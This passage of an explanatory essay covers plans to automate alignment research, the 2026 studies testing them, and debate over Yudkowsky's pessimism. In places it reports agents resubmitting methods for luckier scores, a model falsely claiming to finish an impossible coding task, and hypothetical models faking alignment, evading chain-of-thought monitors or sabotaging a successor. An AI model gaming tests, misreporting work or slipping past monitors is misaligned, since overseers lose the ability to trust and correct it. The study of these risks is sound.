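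That year, Leike told 80,000 Hours that the plan was pretty likely to work. One of his reasons, which Christiano shared, was that for many tasks, including alignment research, judging a result is easier than producing it.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, and Leike now works on alignment at Anthropic. The episode is better evidence about whether a company will give safety the resources it promised than about whether AI can do alignment research, for which it is weak evidence because nobody yet had a model that could do much of that research. The original deadline would have been July 2027, and the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher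 that year.

### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

By the summer of 2026, researchers could test the idea on real systems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents could repair known faults in other models. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

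Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up as a short paper. After a monitoring AI approved the code, the agent trained a small, openly available model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored that model on three to five safety tests, and the agent tried again. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules forbade copying a stronger model's behaviour.

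Chen and colleagues scored a method on each test by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, raising a result from 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1 closes a quarter of the gap. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

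The best methods reduced all ten faults but did not remove them. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, for example, the complete set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents knew nothing about and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the best favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues read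 the result as support for dividing the work so that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

One smaller experiment came closer to the plan of using each generation of AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet brought its score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is direct evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, although Sonnet was only slightly weaker and the audit covered only known faults.

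The same Opus 4.8 did much worse on questions that came without a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models and further credit for chips to write a publishable paper. The human researchers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the researchers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

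The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They proposed hypotheses much like those of the original authors, then dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the API budget unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

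Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work they were grading. But Opus 4.8 did the work in both studies, so the tasks probably explain much of the difference in results. The agents in the first study could try many methods and keep whichever scored best. No program can give a comparable score for choosing a worthwhile hypothesis or noticing that a whole approach has failed.

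In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. It aims to have a fully fledged automated AI researcher by March 2028. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

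### Useful before dangerous

Leike (2026) still defends the basic plan in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than align superintelligence directly. Such a model would work at a human level in the researchers' own field, so they could read and understand what it did. He reasons that if people could in principle work out how to align superintelligence, a model as good as they are could do so too.

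Relying on AI systems to do the research assumes that their good behaviour will last until they are capable enough to do it. Like Yudkowsky, Soares expects many safeguards to fail as a system becomes generally capable, a change he calls the "sharp left turn". If he is right, developers could test a helpful research assistant thoroughly and still learn little about the slightly stronger version they need for the hard problems. If abilities grow more gradually, as Leike expects, developers can adjust their safeguards at each stage.

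Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods, describes a danger that does not require a sudden jump. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls automating the research "a very good plan", but points out that developers first have to align the automated researcher, which may require solving some of the hard problems. In the comments he adds that a misaligned model can be an existential threat long before it could take over the world. If developers use it to design its successor, the model could make the successor loyal to it and leave the takeover to later models.

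The main defence against sabotage of this kind is AI control, a set of methods for getting useful work from a model that may be misaligned. For example, developers can have other models check its work, set traps that reveal whether it cheats, and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Hubinger doubts that the chain of thought will reveal every attempt, because a model could ruin a study by reversing the sign of a result, which takes little reasoning. A commenter replied that a model sabotaging the research would have to reason at length to avoid being caught by cross-checks and well-designed traps.

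That defence may be getting weaker. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), reports that the company is less and less able to rely on reading the chain of thought. Its models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they say their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

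Another commenter on Hubinger's essay compared the plan to mathematical induction, arguing that today's models are aligned and each generation can supervise one that is only slightly smarter, so the chain can continue. Hubinger replied that AI progress is exponential, which would make the gap between successive generations grow. A third participant, who had worked on an index of AI capabilities, objected that this depends on the units. The length of tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially, but the index has risen by a roughly constant amount each year. The disagreement remains unsettled because neither measure captures how hard it is for one generation to check the next.

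### Research that has no score

Checking is the weakest step in the plan, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, assumes that the first research agents are honest enough not to pursue hidden goals. It describes a chain in which each generation of agents works with people to estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own objective. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new agents and has them work on the next estimate.

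Experts can readily agree whether a proof is valid or a program runs, but estimating whether a powerful AI is scheming depends on judgements that people make badly and cannot easily test. Nobody can safely give the AI a chance to seize power and watch what it does, so researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well this evidence applies to the powerful AI.

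Combining the evidence is also difficult, because the tests may share a flaw. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people initially give an AI a 50% chance of scheming, then run ten tests. An honest AI passes every test, while a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent and the AI passes all ten, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that all ten tests depend on the same mistaken assumption, which would let any scheming AI through, the probability falls only to about 17%.

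Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared mistakes to be more common when AI does the research. Copies of one model have the same training and blind spots, whereas separate groups of people tend to make different mistakes and criticise each other. Developers also train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Models already misreport their work on difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of trials.

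Human scientists misjudge evidence too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Scientists eventually correct such errors by running an experiment that exposes them, but in alignment that experiment could be the deployment of a misaligned superintelligence.

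Christiano and Leike's claim that research is easier to check than to produce holds for much of the daily work, including code, experiments and the repair of known faults. It is much less certain for the final judgement that a system is safe, where a mistake could make the rest of the work useless. Bowkis and colleagues suggest splitting such judgements into parts that people can assess, or training agents on problems with known answers and hoping that the skill carries over. They regard both as unsolved research problems, and it is not clear that people could check an AI's solutions to them either.

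### Capabilities speed up too

Even if AI can do reliable alignment research, developers gain little time when it speeds up capabilities research by as much. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs 20 more years of research and a dangerous system is four years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment will take two years, and the dangerous system will arrive in about five months. Researchers will have done a fifth of the necessary work by then, the same share as without AI. To finish in time, they would need AI to speed up alignment research at least five times as much as it speeds up capabilities research.

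A leading developer could stop making its AI more capable and put all the new labour into alignment while it is ahead. But its lead shrinks if its competitors also have AI researchers. The developer with a one-year lead and a thirtyfold speed-up would lose that lead in about five weeks if AI made its competitors ten times as fast. It would have time for about three years' worth of research instead of thirty.

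Capabilities research may speed up more than alignment research because developers can usually measure quickly whether a model has become better at a task. Similar feedback helped Chen and colleagues' agents, which could test a method in half an hour. But more serious alignment failures may appear only when a model works alone for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

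The work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up research. If people have to do 20% of the work at their usual speed, research can become at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. If they have to do only 5%, the limit is twenty times. Leike says that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small part of his team's time, which favours the higher limit. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed suggest that this small part may be the hardest to automate. Capabilities research also needs judgement, so the same limit could delay the deadline.

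Companies decide how to divide AI labour between alignment and capabilities research, and they have strong reasons to use it for capabilities. The two kinds of research also overlap. Pachocki notes that two of the most important advances in alignment, training on human feedback and reading the chain of thought, were closely tied to general progress in AI. He prioritises automated research partly because it could help with alignment, but warns that progress on alignment may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough. OpenAI says much the same in *Research acceleration*, and adds that whoever builds an automated AI researcher also has an automated safety researcher.

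OpenAI's own data suggest that safety work will not get more computing power by default when other work is restricted. In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra, the company's most capable class of models. Over the following week, OpenAI cut the computing power for Astra training experiments by 59%, but its researchers moved about 85% of that computing power to experiments on other models. The figures do not show how much of this work concerned safety.

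Many researchers see automation itself as a danger. Lermen (2026) cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Leike, who is much more optimistic, also warns that capabilities may start to improve so fast that there is little time left to work out how to align superintelligence.

### Leike's case and Hubinger's

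Leike and Hubinger, who work on alignment at Anthropic, both think that the models of the time were fairly well aligned, that aligning systems smarter than people is an unsolved problem, and that AI should do as much of the research as possible. They differ in how much they conclude from the progress so far.

Leike was nervous early in 2025, when companies were making heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, and some of the resulting models lied or cheated on tests. He then saw these problems shrink. Anthropic mainly measures alignment with an automated audit, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third judges the result. On this measure, the Claude models released in September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those released in May. Simple changes to the training data reduced one type of dangerous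 behaviour to almost nothing. Leike concluded that a fairly small part of the improvement came from models behaving well because they recognised the tests.

He also saw Claude take over more of his team's work. By January 2026 it was writing almost all the research code, running standard experiments and reading most transcripts of model behaviour. From this he concluded that a human-level alignment researcher was a series of small improvements away. He admitted that his team had spent much of 2025 working on hard tasks without clear answers and had made little progress. But he thought researchers could work around this by making more of alignment measurable, or by letting models try many ideas and repeating the most interesting results.

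Hubinger thinks this progress came on the easy version of the problem. He uses a chart by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah that compares alignment's possible levels of difficulty to those of building a steam engine, landing on the Moon, and solving P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away faults they can see, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. But he thinks it could be as hard as the Moon landing, because developers have not yet had to supervise models whose work they cannot understand, and the misaligned models they have found were bad at hiding their misalignment.

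In early 2024, Hubinger described three ways a model could become misaligned in training and estimated the probability that each would be a catastrophic problem. The first was that a model becomes misaligned just by learning to predict text. He gave this a probability of 5–10%, which he has since lowered to 1–5%. The second was that later training brings out a misaligned character that the model has learned to imitate, which he put at 10–15%. He expects more capable models to produce characters that hide their intentions better.

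He gave the highest figure, 20–25%, to training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such tasks reward gaining money and influence, and a model that develops lasting goals of its own may pretend to be aligned so that developers do not change those goals. Companies had done little of this training when he wrote, so the good results up to then were weak evidence that it would be safe. Leike's evidence also covers little of this training, and he wrote before the security incidents of summer 2026.

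Hubinger wants people to work on the hard problems now instead of leaving them to future models. He expects alignment research to still need a lot of human involvement when it reaches those problems, and he expects people who have never worked on them to be poor judges of what the AI produces. He also thinks the automated researchers may get too little time if companies are racing each other.

### Results that would move each side

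More good scores on tests for known faults should change few minds, because Hubinger already expects developers to fix the faults they can see. A pessimist should become more hopeful if agents passed a version of Kirgis and colleagues' test that used open alignment questions and covered many fields instead of two cases. Stronger evidence could come from a test that Bowkis and colleagues propose, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a large body of research and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If reviewers reliably found errors in work too difficult for them to produce, checking, the plan's weakest step, would look much more reliable. Pessimists would also have reason to reconsider if researchers examined both the behaviour and the internal workings of models trained heavily on long real-world tasks and found that the models stayed honest.

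An optimist should become more worried if hidden errors regularly got past reviewers, or if a model that had passed every audit turned out to have been sabotaging research. Leike's view would also be weaker if alignment gains disappeared during later training for other skills. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains they found would last. A less dramatic warning would be another year without progress on tasks that lack clear answers, particularly if agents kept improving at everything developers can score.

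Both sides also need to know how much AI is speeding up alignment research and capabilities research separately. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers AI progress in general, and the figures OpenAI published in September cover its whole research organisation, so neither separates the two. If a company reported that AI had made its alignment research five times as fast and its capabilities research twice as fast, the deadline argument would be much weaker. If it reported the reverse, automation would be bringing the deadline closer faster than it was helping researchers meet it.

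## How AI safety researchers received the pessimism

Yudkowsky's argument became public in November 2021, years before anyone could test automated alignment research. Over the next two years, AI safety researchers debated whether he was right, whether he should talk that way, and how far to trust his numbers. Some who accepted his forecast disliked the attitude he recommended, and some who were unsure about the forecast found the attitude healthy, so praise or criticism of his posts doesn't reliably show what people thought the odds were.

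### Gloom that fulfils itself

Yudkowsky reported one early objection in a preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had reminded him that gloom about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it is impossible will not try it. Yudkowsky then qualified his chatroom remarks, saying he thought at least some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that his gloom was about what happens after the technology spreads further. He urged anyone who felt the same way to consider joining whichever developer was in front, without being too picky. Even if somebody else ended the world a year later, he wrote, that was better than ending it immediately. He had been more dismissive of short delays in the chat, where he asked what a delay would be for.

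Critch's point matters for agreements between developers because each developer's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies would each hold back a dangerous system if at least 60% sure that the other would too. If both start out 70% sure, both hold back, as each expected. A gloomy forecast that first lowered their confidence to 50% would make itself come true, because both would then go ahead.

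Whether a training method works doesn't depend on what people expect, so the warning applies much more to Yudkowsky's assumptions about cooperation than to his claims about alignment. Hopeful talk also carries risks, because a company that holds back after wrongly trusting a competitor may only be letting a more careless developer build advanced AI first.

### The "Death With Dignity" post

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong. He had already used the phrase in the September 2021 chat, where he said he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for a "miracle", meaning that he was wrong about the problem in some way that made it easier, and prepare to take advantage of one. He described this preparation as trying to die with more dignity.

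The post starts from the forecast that humanity will not solve alignment or even try very hard. Yudkowsky thought that Chris Olah's research into the inner workings of AI models would, at best, let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. As in the scenario he had described to Shah, the company would have no remedy, but this time its managers would carry on because the warning was uncertain and competitors were close behind. Yudkowsky still wanted people to do the research, because he thought it more dignified for humanity to die after a warning than without noticing the danger.

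He advised people to stop expecting to win but to keep working anyway. He denied that dignity meant accepting death, since giving up would not improve anyone's chance of survival. But he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard, because he had partly burned himself out when the odds had looked closer to even.

Yudkowsky argued against assuming something false because it is convenient. A researcher might reason that if the objections to a scheme are correct, everybody is dead anyway, so it makes sense to act as if they are wrong. Yudkowsky replied that people who reason like this do it again each time they meet another unpleasant fact. If each assumption independently has a one in five chance of being true, someone who makes three of them is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. He thought that expected utility could justify one such assumption at most. In his view,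 the people who survive would be the ones who had kept working on the problem as it really looked and could use whatever good surprise turned up.

He also told readers not to lie or break ethical rules for the cause. If good people lied to keep others calm or to raise money, nobody could rely on their word when people needed to work together. And he thought extreme, unethical plans do not save the world in practice, so someone who expects to lose gains nothing by giving up their ethics.

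The post's date and ending confused readers. At the end, an imagined reader asks whether the whole post is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, or rather that it is a preview of what he might need to say later. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained in a comment endorsed by Yudkowsky and Soares that only the title and this answer were jokes, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view in his usual colloquial style.

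To prevent misreadings, Bensinger also wrote that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, that it did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and that not everyone there put the chance of success below 5%. The five researchers there who had answered a survey of his a year earlier gave probabilities of catastrophe from 66% to 98%. The largest share of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, did think success very unlikely. But this was not much of a change, because the Financial Times had reported in 2014 that Soares put the chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5%.

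One participant thanked Bensinger for the explanation but said it was no surprise that the post had confused people, because it joked about which of its parts were jokes.

### Measuring dignity in log odds

Yudkowsky defined the unit of dignity in terms of humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds in bits are

L = log₂(p / (1 − p))

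Each additional bit doubles the odds. Going from 1% to 2% changes the odds from 1:99 to 1:49, which adds log₂(99/49), or about 1.01 bits. Going from 50% to 51% changes them from 1:1 to 51:49, which adds log₂(51/49), or about 0.06 bits. Both changes raise the probability of survival by one percentage point, but the first adds nearly 18 times as much dignity.

| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Percentage points gained |
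|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |

The unit makes sense if efforts multiply each other's effect. Ten projects that each doubled the odds would bring survival from 0.1% to just over 50%, although any one alone would add only a tenth of a percentage point. Efforts could multiply this way if several unlikely things all had to go right, because doubling the chance of any one of them would double the chance of the whole. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that enough people would contribute enough bits for humanity to survive, but he told readers not to get their hopes up, because he expected further bad news to outweigh the gains.

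Log odds are harmless for choosing between projects if people first work out the overall chance of survival with each project. A higher probability always means higher log odds, so both measures rank the projects the same way. The rankings can differ if someone averages the gains in bits across scenarios. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be very hard, with a 1% chance of survival, or moderately hard, with a 50% chance. One project would raise the 1% to 2%, and a second would raise the 50% to 60%. The first adds an average of 0.51 bits and the second adds 0.29, but the first raises the overall chance of survival by half a percentage point and the second raises it by five. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this mistake by using humanity's overall odds, but a reader who thinks about dignity one scenario at a time could easily make it.

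Bits are also a bad guide to how much of one's life to give up for the cause. A person who wants people to survive should care about percentage points, and a one-bit gain, which doubles the odds of survival, adds about 17 times as many percentage points when the chance is 50% as when it is 1%. Yudkowsky seems to have gone by percentage points himself, since he wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, and that such times matter more.

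Readers could not convert bits into a chance of survival without also knowing the starting probability, which Yudkowsky gave only as a joke about doubling the chance "from 0% to 0%". Readers disagreed about what he meant. One saw no reason not to take him at his word, and another assumed he was rounding. Bensinger was sure the zero was not literal and said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's real figure were as low as one in a billion.

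The best defence of the unit is psychological. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that people who see no decent chance of reaching a goal often do nothing at all. Changing this tendency is hard, but they could instead persuade themselves that success is likely, or adopt a goal they can make progress on, such as raising the log odds. Either can lead to worse decisions, but a false belief probably does more damage, because people base other beliefs on it. A commenter on a different reply to Yudkowsky added that people may be able to tell which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero.

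### Motivation

The commenter AI_WAIFU opened one of the most prominent replies with an obscene refusal. AI_WAIFU wrote that, whatever the odds, trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up. AI_WAIFU doubted that anyone with that goal would fight as hard, and did not want to survive and then remember having adopted it. Bensinger pointed out that this was a claim about psychology, not the probability of doom. He thought Yudkowsky was trying to keep people from losing sight of reality, while AI_WAIFU was trying to keep them from losing motivation. He advised readers to try both attitudes and keep whichever worked for them.

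Another commenter was less certain than Yudkowsky that humanity would fail, but welcomed the advice not to depend on believing in success. The commenter compared it to falling out of an illusion and noticing one's feet on the ground.

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, proposed a different slogan within nine days, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is far behind loses by trying to limit the damage, and should instead work out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plan for drawing one, however unlikely that is. Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, and he thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's. He objected that "dying with dignity" reminded him of terminally ill patients who end their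 own lives, and that he needed hope to get up each morning. He was very confident that Yudkowsky's phrase was counterproductive for him, but not that his own would suit people in general.

Several commenters replied that people facing AI cannot work out their outs the way Magic players can. A person who knows of only one plan may take great risks for it and ruin better chances they never noticed. One commenter expected that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would get in each other's way. Ladish had told readers not to bet on one comfortable improbability, and to start looking for an out if they didn't have one. He thought too few people were trying to make good plans, which worried him more than the dangerous plans some might make.

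A critic answered that it is much easier to do huge damage than to solve alignment, so a few people with bad plans could outweigh many with good ones. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example, though the cult still killed people with nerve gas.

Yudkowsky's post had attracted proposals of this kind despite its warnings. One reader suggested wiring an electrode to the pleasure centres of one researcher's brain, letting a partner control it, and giving both free access to methamphetamine and LSD. The same reader thought people should break ethical rules for even a one in 100,000 improvement in the odds of success. The unit of dignity makes such a gain look large, because going from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000 earns one bit, as much as going from 50% to 67%. Another commenter answered that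 most people judge effects this small so badly that they get the sign wrong. Yudkowsky told the reader to step back and not to damage the reputations of people gathering resources and watching for a real opportunity. Nobody in the discussion reported acting on such a scheme, but the proposal shows why he forbade them.

### Effects on morale and recruitment

Yudkowsky's post brought some people closer to alignment research. One reader said that the post, together with a report on an unsolved alignment problem, had made them realise that nobody knew what to do and had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. Another was motivated more by the thought that their friends and family would soon die than by the idea of dignity, and was considering leaving a well-paid job to look for ways to prevent a catastrophe.

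The pessimism discouraged others. Ladish said a leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that they were less motivated because Yudkowsky constantly said every plan would fail. Ladish took this as proof that the effect was real, but did not know how large it was.

Part of the complaint was that Yudkowsky offered researchers nothing to do instead. The participant who had questioned Bensinger about the joke said some people felt abandoned, since Yudkowsky expected most other approaches to fail along with MIRI's. Bensinger recommended trying new approaches to alignment, helping people think more clearly about the problem, and building skilled teams that would be ready if somebody made a breakthrough.

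One reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears and asked for advice on coping. The reader guessed, without data, that between 10% and 40% of AI researchers were badly hurt by thinking about doom. A climate activist answered that members of their movement had become so depressed that burnout threatened the movement, and that it now ran training on preventing burnout. They had found that people can keep working without optimism. On 13 April 2022, less than two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, a LessWrong member published a guide to confronting doom, and in May 2023 another published a collection of mental-health resources for people worried about alignment.

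The post also put off at least one newcomer, who had found it because they recognised Yudkowsky's name from his earlier writing on rationality. The newcomer asked why everyone on the site agreed that AI would inevitably destroy humanity. Several members replied that they did not agree, and one explained that some people upvote posts that help the discussion, whether or not they accept the conclusions. The newcomer returned months later and called the community cult-like, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism.

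The post received more than 500 comments, though readers with strong feelings were probably more likely to comment. The comments show that the post recruited some people and hurt others, but not which effect was larger or what most AI safety researchers thought.

### How much to trust Yudkowsky's estimate

Many people who care about AI risk cannot judge the technical arguments themselves, so they rely partly on experts. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel warned them against giving Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom too much weight. Garfinkel noted that he wrote most of the post after "Death With Dignity" appeared. Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that his own team would be able to develop AGI before 2010. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technology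 was at best fairly mixed and that he tended to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel therefore argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who seemed smart and had spent a reasonable amount of time thinking about AI risk.

These failed predictions are good evidence that Yudkowsky can be very wrong about dates and about what a small team can do. They are weaker evidence about how hard alignment is, a question on which nobody yet had a track record to compare with his.

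Several people who replied agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but disagreed about how to account for this. One suggested correcting his estimates for overconfidence and then giving the corrected worldview significant weight, whereas Garfinkel would give more weight to cautious researchers with better-calibrated estimates. Another commenter said that someone without much expertise in AI could reasonably defer to Yudkowsky's worldview without correcting it.

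They also argued about what deference is for. One commenter supposed that Yudkowsky's probabilities are twice as high as they should be, so that the claims he is 90% sure of are true only 45% of the time. Forecasters are often scored with a logarithmic rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and under this rule he would do worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. The commenter accepted that, on this measure, people should perhaps defer to him less than to an ordinary member of the effective altruism movement. But the commenter argued that grantmaking is different, because funders have to decide which problems to take seriously, and one early, correct idea could help them more than a hundred accurate probabilities. Another commenter objected that this makes Yudkowsky unusually innovative but gives no reason to trust his risk estimates more than those of other researchers.

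The correction may matter less in practice than the argument implies. Halving a 98% probability of catastrophe still leaves 49%, which is more than enough reason to work on the problem. The correction matters more for plans that are only worthwhile if humanity survives, and for anyone deciding whether to act as though catastrophe were inevitable.

Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either defended his overall claim about deference more explicitly or left it out. He still stood by some of his other points.

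### What DeepMind's alignment team disputed

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated each of the 43 claims in *AGI Ruin* on a scale from agree to disagree. Victoria Krakovna, a team member, posted the results in August 2022 as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The post lists the claims that drew the most agreement, disagreement and controversy.

| Response | Claims | Examples |
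|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | AI will not stop at human ability; an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over; training a system towards a goal does not make it want that goal |
| Most disagreement | 4 | A pivotal act is necessary; a world that survives would probably have a plan by now |
| Most controversial | 16 | The world cannot decide not to build AGI; weak AI is not enough; capabilities generalise further than alignment |
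| On none of these lists | 14 | Developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try |

The nine most accepted claims are all about what AI systems can do and how hard they are to align or contain. The four most rejected are about what people must do or are failing to do. Several technical claims were also controversial, so the team did not fully accept Yudkowsky's view of AI. The team was split on whether countries and companies can cooperate and whether weak AI can stop the other developers, and the deadline argument depends on both being impossible.

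One member thought it was feasible for Western AI companies to cooperate. This might be enough to end the most dangerous period or at least gain time, especially if timelines were short, presumably because fewer competitors would have caught up by then. Another thought an agreement was very unlikely but said that extreme circumstances can produce extreme political changes.

The team agreed that something has to end the period of danger. They objected to the pivotal act partly because most of them did not think this required a single decisive move by a small group. One member wrote that a few people want to build a tremendously ambitious AGI and that the vast majority of the world would support not building it. This member thought an AGI could do more good by explaining the risks or helping to improve regulation and alignment research.

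The counts overstate how much of the pessimism the team shared, because members often accepted a claim but denied that it made catastrophe likely. Krakovna's post says the team should have scored these two judgments separately. For example, everyone who commented on the claim about the first critical try mostly agreed with it, but two called it misleading and cited Christiano's objection that people can learn from earlier failures. Another claim is that some problems will first appear only in dangerous situations. One member called this "misleadingly true" because researchers can create similar examples beforehand.

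*AGI Ruin* claims that knowing a medium-strength AI plans to kill everyone does not let people build a stronger one without such a plan. One member of DeepMind's safety team mostly agreed, but thought that conclusive evidence of such a plan in an existing prototype would completely change how companies and governments discuss the risk. In the warning Yudkowsky had imagined at DeepMind, the evidence was never conclusive, which gave the managers a reason to continue. When a reader asked whether the safety team could shut down a project, Krakovna replied that it could only make recommendations. She hoped that good relationships with decision-makers would help, but doubted that any team could have complete control, because people who wanted to run a project could leave and start their own company.

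Eight people are too few to represent the field, or even DeepMind, whose two alignment teams had about 20 to 25 full-time staff that summer. Some of the eight rated Yudkowsky's original claims and others rated one- or two-sentence summaries. The published table sorts each row from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't work out any individual's overall view from it. The survey is still better evidence about substance than the forum comments, because the members answered the same list of claims and explained many of their ratings.

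One of the eight said they had often written down the arguments they agreed with, and saw little new use for *AGI Ruin* except to shock people into action. Krakovna's post listed work that the team's disagreements might justify, including cooperation to avoid unaligned AGI, better monitoring of what models can do, and more research into how models work internally.

Around the end of 2023, Krakovna wrote that the team was working on basically everything on that list. She had not repeated the survey, but she expected that the team's opinions had stayed much the same or moved somewhat towards disagreement with Yudkowsky. Progress on governance that year had made her somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation. The best language models also seemed to show surprisingly little goal-directed behaviour for their capability, and their ability to deceive lagged a little behind their usefulness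 for alignment research, although she warned that this could change. She had hoped that other groups would run the same survey. A few people had asked her for the template, but no other group appeared to have used it.

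## How a risk estimate changes with its time horizon

In *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, a forum reader asked how Ord, an Oxford philosopher, could put the chance of humanity dying from AI this century at only one in ten, when MIRI's view seemed so different. The reader was comparing figures that don't measure quite the same thing. Ord's estimate covers a hundred years, while Yudkowsky's joke about a 0% chance of survival had no date. Ord was also estimating existential catastrophe, which people could survive. Part of the gap is a real disagreement about how dangerous AI is, and part comes from the different dates and definitions.

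### Adding up the risk

Divide the future into periods. Let pᵢ be the probability that AGI arrives in period i, and rᵢ the conditional risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives then. The total is

P(catastrophe) = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

If AGI may never arrive, the arrival probabilities add up to less than 1, and the missing part contributes no risk.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster now at the AI Futures Project, made a forecast of this kind in September 2022. He knew of many surveys on how likely a catastrophe was or when AGI would arrive, but none on how the risk depended on when AGI arrived. So he posted *Forecasting thread* (2022) under the name elifland, inviting others to estimate this and giving his own estimates, which he called exploratory. The last two columns of the table keep his conditional risks but replace his timeline with an invented one in which AGI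 probably comes much sooner.

| AGI arrives | Conditional risk | Lifland's chance of arrival | Points of risk | Invented chance of arrival | Points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
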